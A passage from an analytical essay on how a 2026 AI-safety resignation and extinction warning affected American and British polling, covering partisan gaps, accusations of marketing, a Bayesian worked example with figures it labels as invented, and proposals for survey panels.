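But the comparison works only if one group missed the news, and Coxon was on Fox News the day after he resigned. It also works only if both groups were on parallel paths beforehand, which they probably weren't. By March 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov that they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. That question is broader, and not every Democrat is a liberal, but the result suggests that the gap had opened at least six months before the thread.

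The larger problem is that the baseline is about three years old. The 19 points include the effects of every model release, warning, election and data center since 2023. What an analyst needs is the figure for liberals from just before the thread. Here are three possibilities, all invented:

| Liberals concerned in late August 2026 | Change by September |
|---|---|
| 50% | +11 |
| 59% | +2 |
| 64% | −3 |

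Each fits YouGov's published figures. Even the change in the right-hand column would only be an upper limit on what anyone could learn from timing, because it would also include the effects of Kokotajlo, Christiano and perhaps Amodei. Chance could also easily produce a difference of up to about 10 points if each poll included about 300 liberals.

Concern can also rise without a famous warning, as it did by 6 points among all Americans in spring 2025.

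Warnings may still have contributed to the split over the three years. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages that told people to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. If the two groups usually respond this way, years of warnings from the industry would widen the gap between them. Trump's dismissals could have had the same result by reassuring his supporters, and nobody has separated the two effects.

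The partisan split is also smaller on some questions. In the *Politico* poll, 60 percent of Trump voters and 70 percent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll of 18–21 September, found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Perhaps Republicans are more willing to admit that a risk exists than to call it urgent.

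In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its results to "a series of warnings" that week. Citing a series of warnings is better than citing a single cause, but the increase can only be measured from the last time YouGov asked. If that was months earlier, the increase has the same problem as the American one.

### Charges of publicity and marketing

Critics made two accusations. The first was that the warning was a marketing stunt for Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. A company that warns its product might end the world also implies that the product is powerful. The second was that campaigners for regulation had organized the warning.

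Coxon answered the first charge in his interview with Axios. He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. This is good evidence because leaving then cost him money, but it isn't quite complete. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and talk of powerful AI might raise their value too. However, he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which would be an odd way to promote either.

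His answer doesn't cover Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. Some people thought Hubinger's post was calculated, others a terrible blunder. Telling investors that the company has no plan to control its future products would be a risky way to advertise, so the post was more likely sincere.

There is better evidence of coordination. Lambert reports that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. He also guesses that Coxon told AI safety groups, and perhaps politicians, in advance and asked them to spread the word. The Sanders post Lambert links to went up at about 11:14 the next morning, 15 hours after the thread, which is consistent with either a planned post or an ordinary reaction. Lambert concludes that this was "opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign, and that nobody involved knew how far the thread would spread.

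Planning publicity doesn't make somebody insincere. The organizers of the pause letter, for example, collected signatures for weeks before publishing it. But coordination changes what others can learn from Coxon's case, because a researcher who resigns without a newspaper story ready is doing something different.

The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, listed his interviews and pointed out that he wanted governments to regulate AI and slow it down. Fortune, by contrast, complained that he failed to answer the essential question of what to do. But he had said that "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" might be necessary, as NDTV reported.

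Lambert defends Coxon as genuine, but thinks extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. The public may be similarly divided. About half of those in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are roughly right, at least about a quarter of Americans think those leaders are sincere about the danger but don't trust them.

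Neither result measures a loss of credibility. Both questions were about leaders, whereas Coxon was an employee who had quit. Neither result came with an earlier figure for comparison, so the suspicion about marketing may have been just as common in August.

Some of the harm could also come much later. In his thread, Coxon named the end of the decade. Hubinger put the risk at more than 10 percent within ten years, and added that the risk from present models was low. If the decade passes uneventfully, many people may remember the warnings as a false alarm, even though that would not prove either man wrong.

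### A Bayesian example

No single poll can answer the question, so an analyst has to judge the evidence as a whole. *The numbers in this example are invented.* Suppose the analyst started out 50 percent sure that by the end of September the resignation had raised the share of Americans concerned about extinction by at least 3 percentage points.

The evidence consists of the huge reach, the insiders' support, the rise among liberals since 2023, the lack of one among conservatives, the unchanged answers about daily life and AI's last place on a list of issues. Suppose the analyst thinks there was a 60 percent chance of seeing evidence like this if the claim is true. The figure is not higher because a successful warning would probably have left clearer marks in the last three. If the claim is false, suppose the chance was 25 percent, since the summer's incidents and three years of growing division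 could have produced much the same polls. Then

probability of the claim = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.30 / 0.425 ≈ 71%

So the analyst should think the claim more likely than before, but far from certain. Someone who began at 30 percent would end at about 51 percent. Someone else might begin at 50 percent but think other events could easily have produced the same evidence. If they therefore put the chance of seeing that evidence when the claim is false at 45 percent instead of 25, they would end at 57 percent.

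The calculation deliberately treats the evidence as one package. People answered all five September polls after the same week of news, so the polls are not five independent reasons to credit Coxon. An analyst who applied the ratio of 0.6 to 0.25, or 2.4, separately to each poll would multiply the odds by 2.4⁵, or about 80, and end up 99 percent sure.

The 71 percent also applies only to a rise in concern by the end of September. An analyst would need other evidence and another calculation to say whether the rise lasted or whether people trusted the warners less.

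### What to prepare before the next episode

Researchers could easily have collected almost all the data missing from this case in August, but they can't collect it now. The most useful source would have been a standing panel, a group of people who answer the same questions every few months. Annenberg had one and finished interviewing it on 19 July, seven weeks before the thread, with 93 percent of the people from the previous round taking part again. But it had not asked about extinction, and one extra question would have provided the missing baseline.

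The panel would also need around 3,900 people, compared with Annenberg's 1,241, to detect a 3-point change reliably if answers varied about as much as they did in Annenberg's survey. Annenberg interviewed half of its summer sample in June and the other half in July. An evaluator could split the panel the same way, keep one half in reserve to interview in the days after a warning, and run later rounds after a month and six months.

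The questions should be fixed in advance:

- YouGov's question about the end of the human race, because it already has readings from 2023 onwards;
- the two issues that matter most to the respondent;
- how far the respondent trusts people who warn about the dangers of AI;
- support for local data centers, which other AI news should affect more than a warning about extinction does.

The evaluator also needs a rule for which episodes to study, such as every public resignation over safety at a listed set of companies. Otherwise people will use the panel only for warnings that are already famous, and nobody will learn what an ordinary one achieves. Somebody should keep a log of product releases and incidents, and save each post's view count every hour.

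Finally, supporters and critics should write down what they expect before they see any results. A supporter might predict that concern will rise by 5 points and that half the rise will last a month. A critic might predict that trust in the people who warn will fall by 5 points. The explanations for Coxon's reach can also be tested. If the main reason was anger about data centers, concern should rise most among people who oppose them. If it was support from insiders, the next resignation that current staff publicly endorse should spread much further than one they ignore. If it was mostly luck, the next resignation will probably get a few million views, whoever endorses it.
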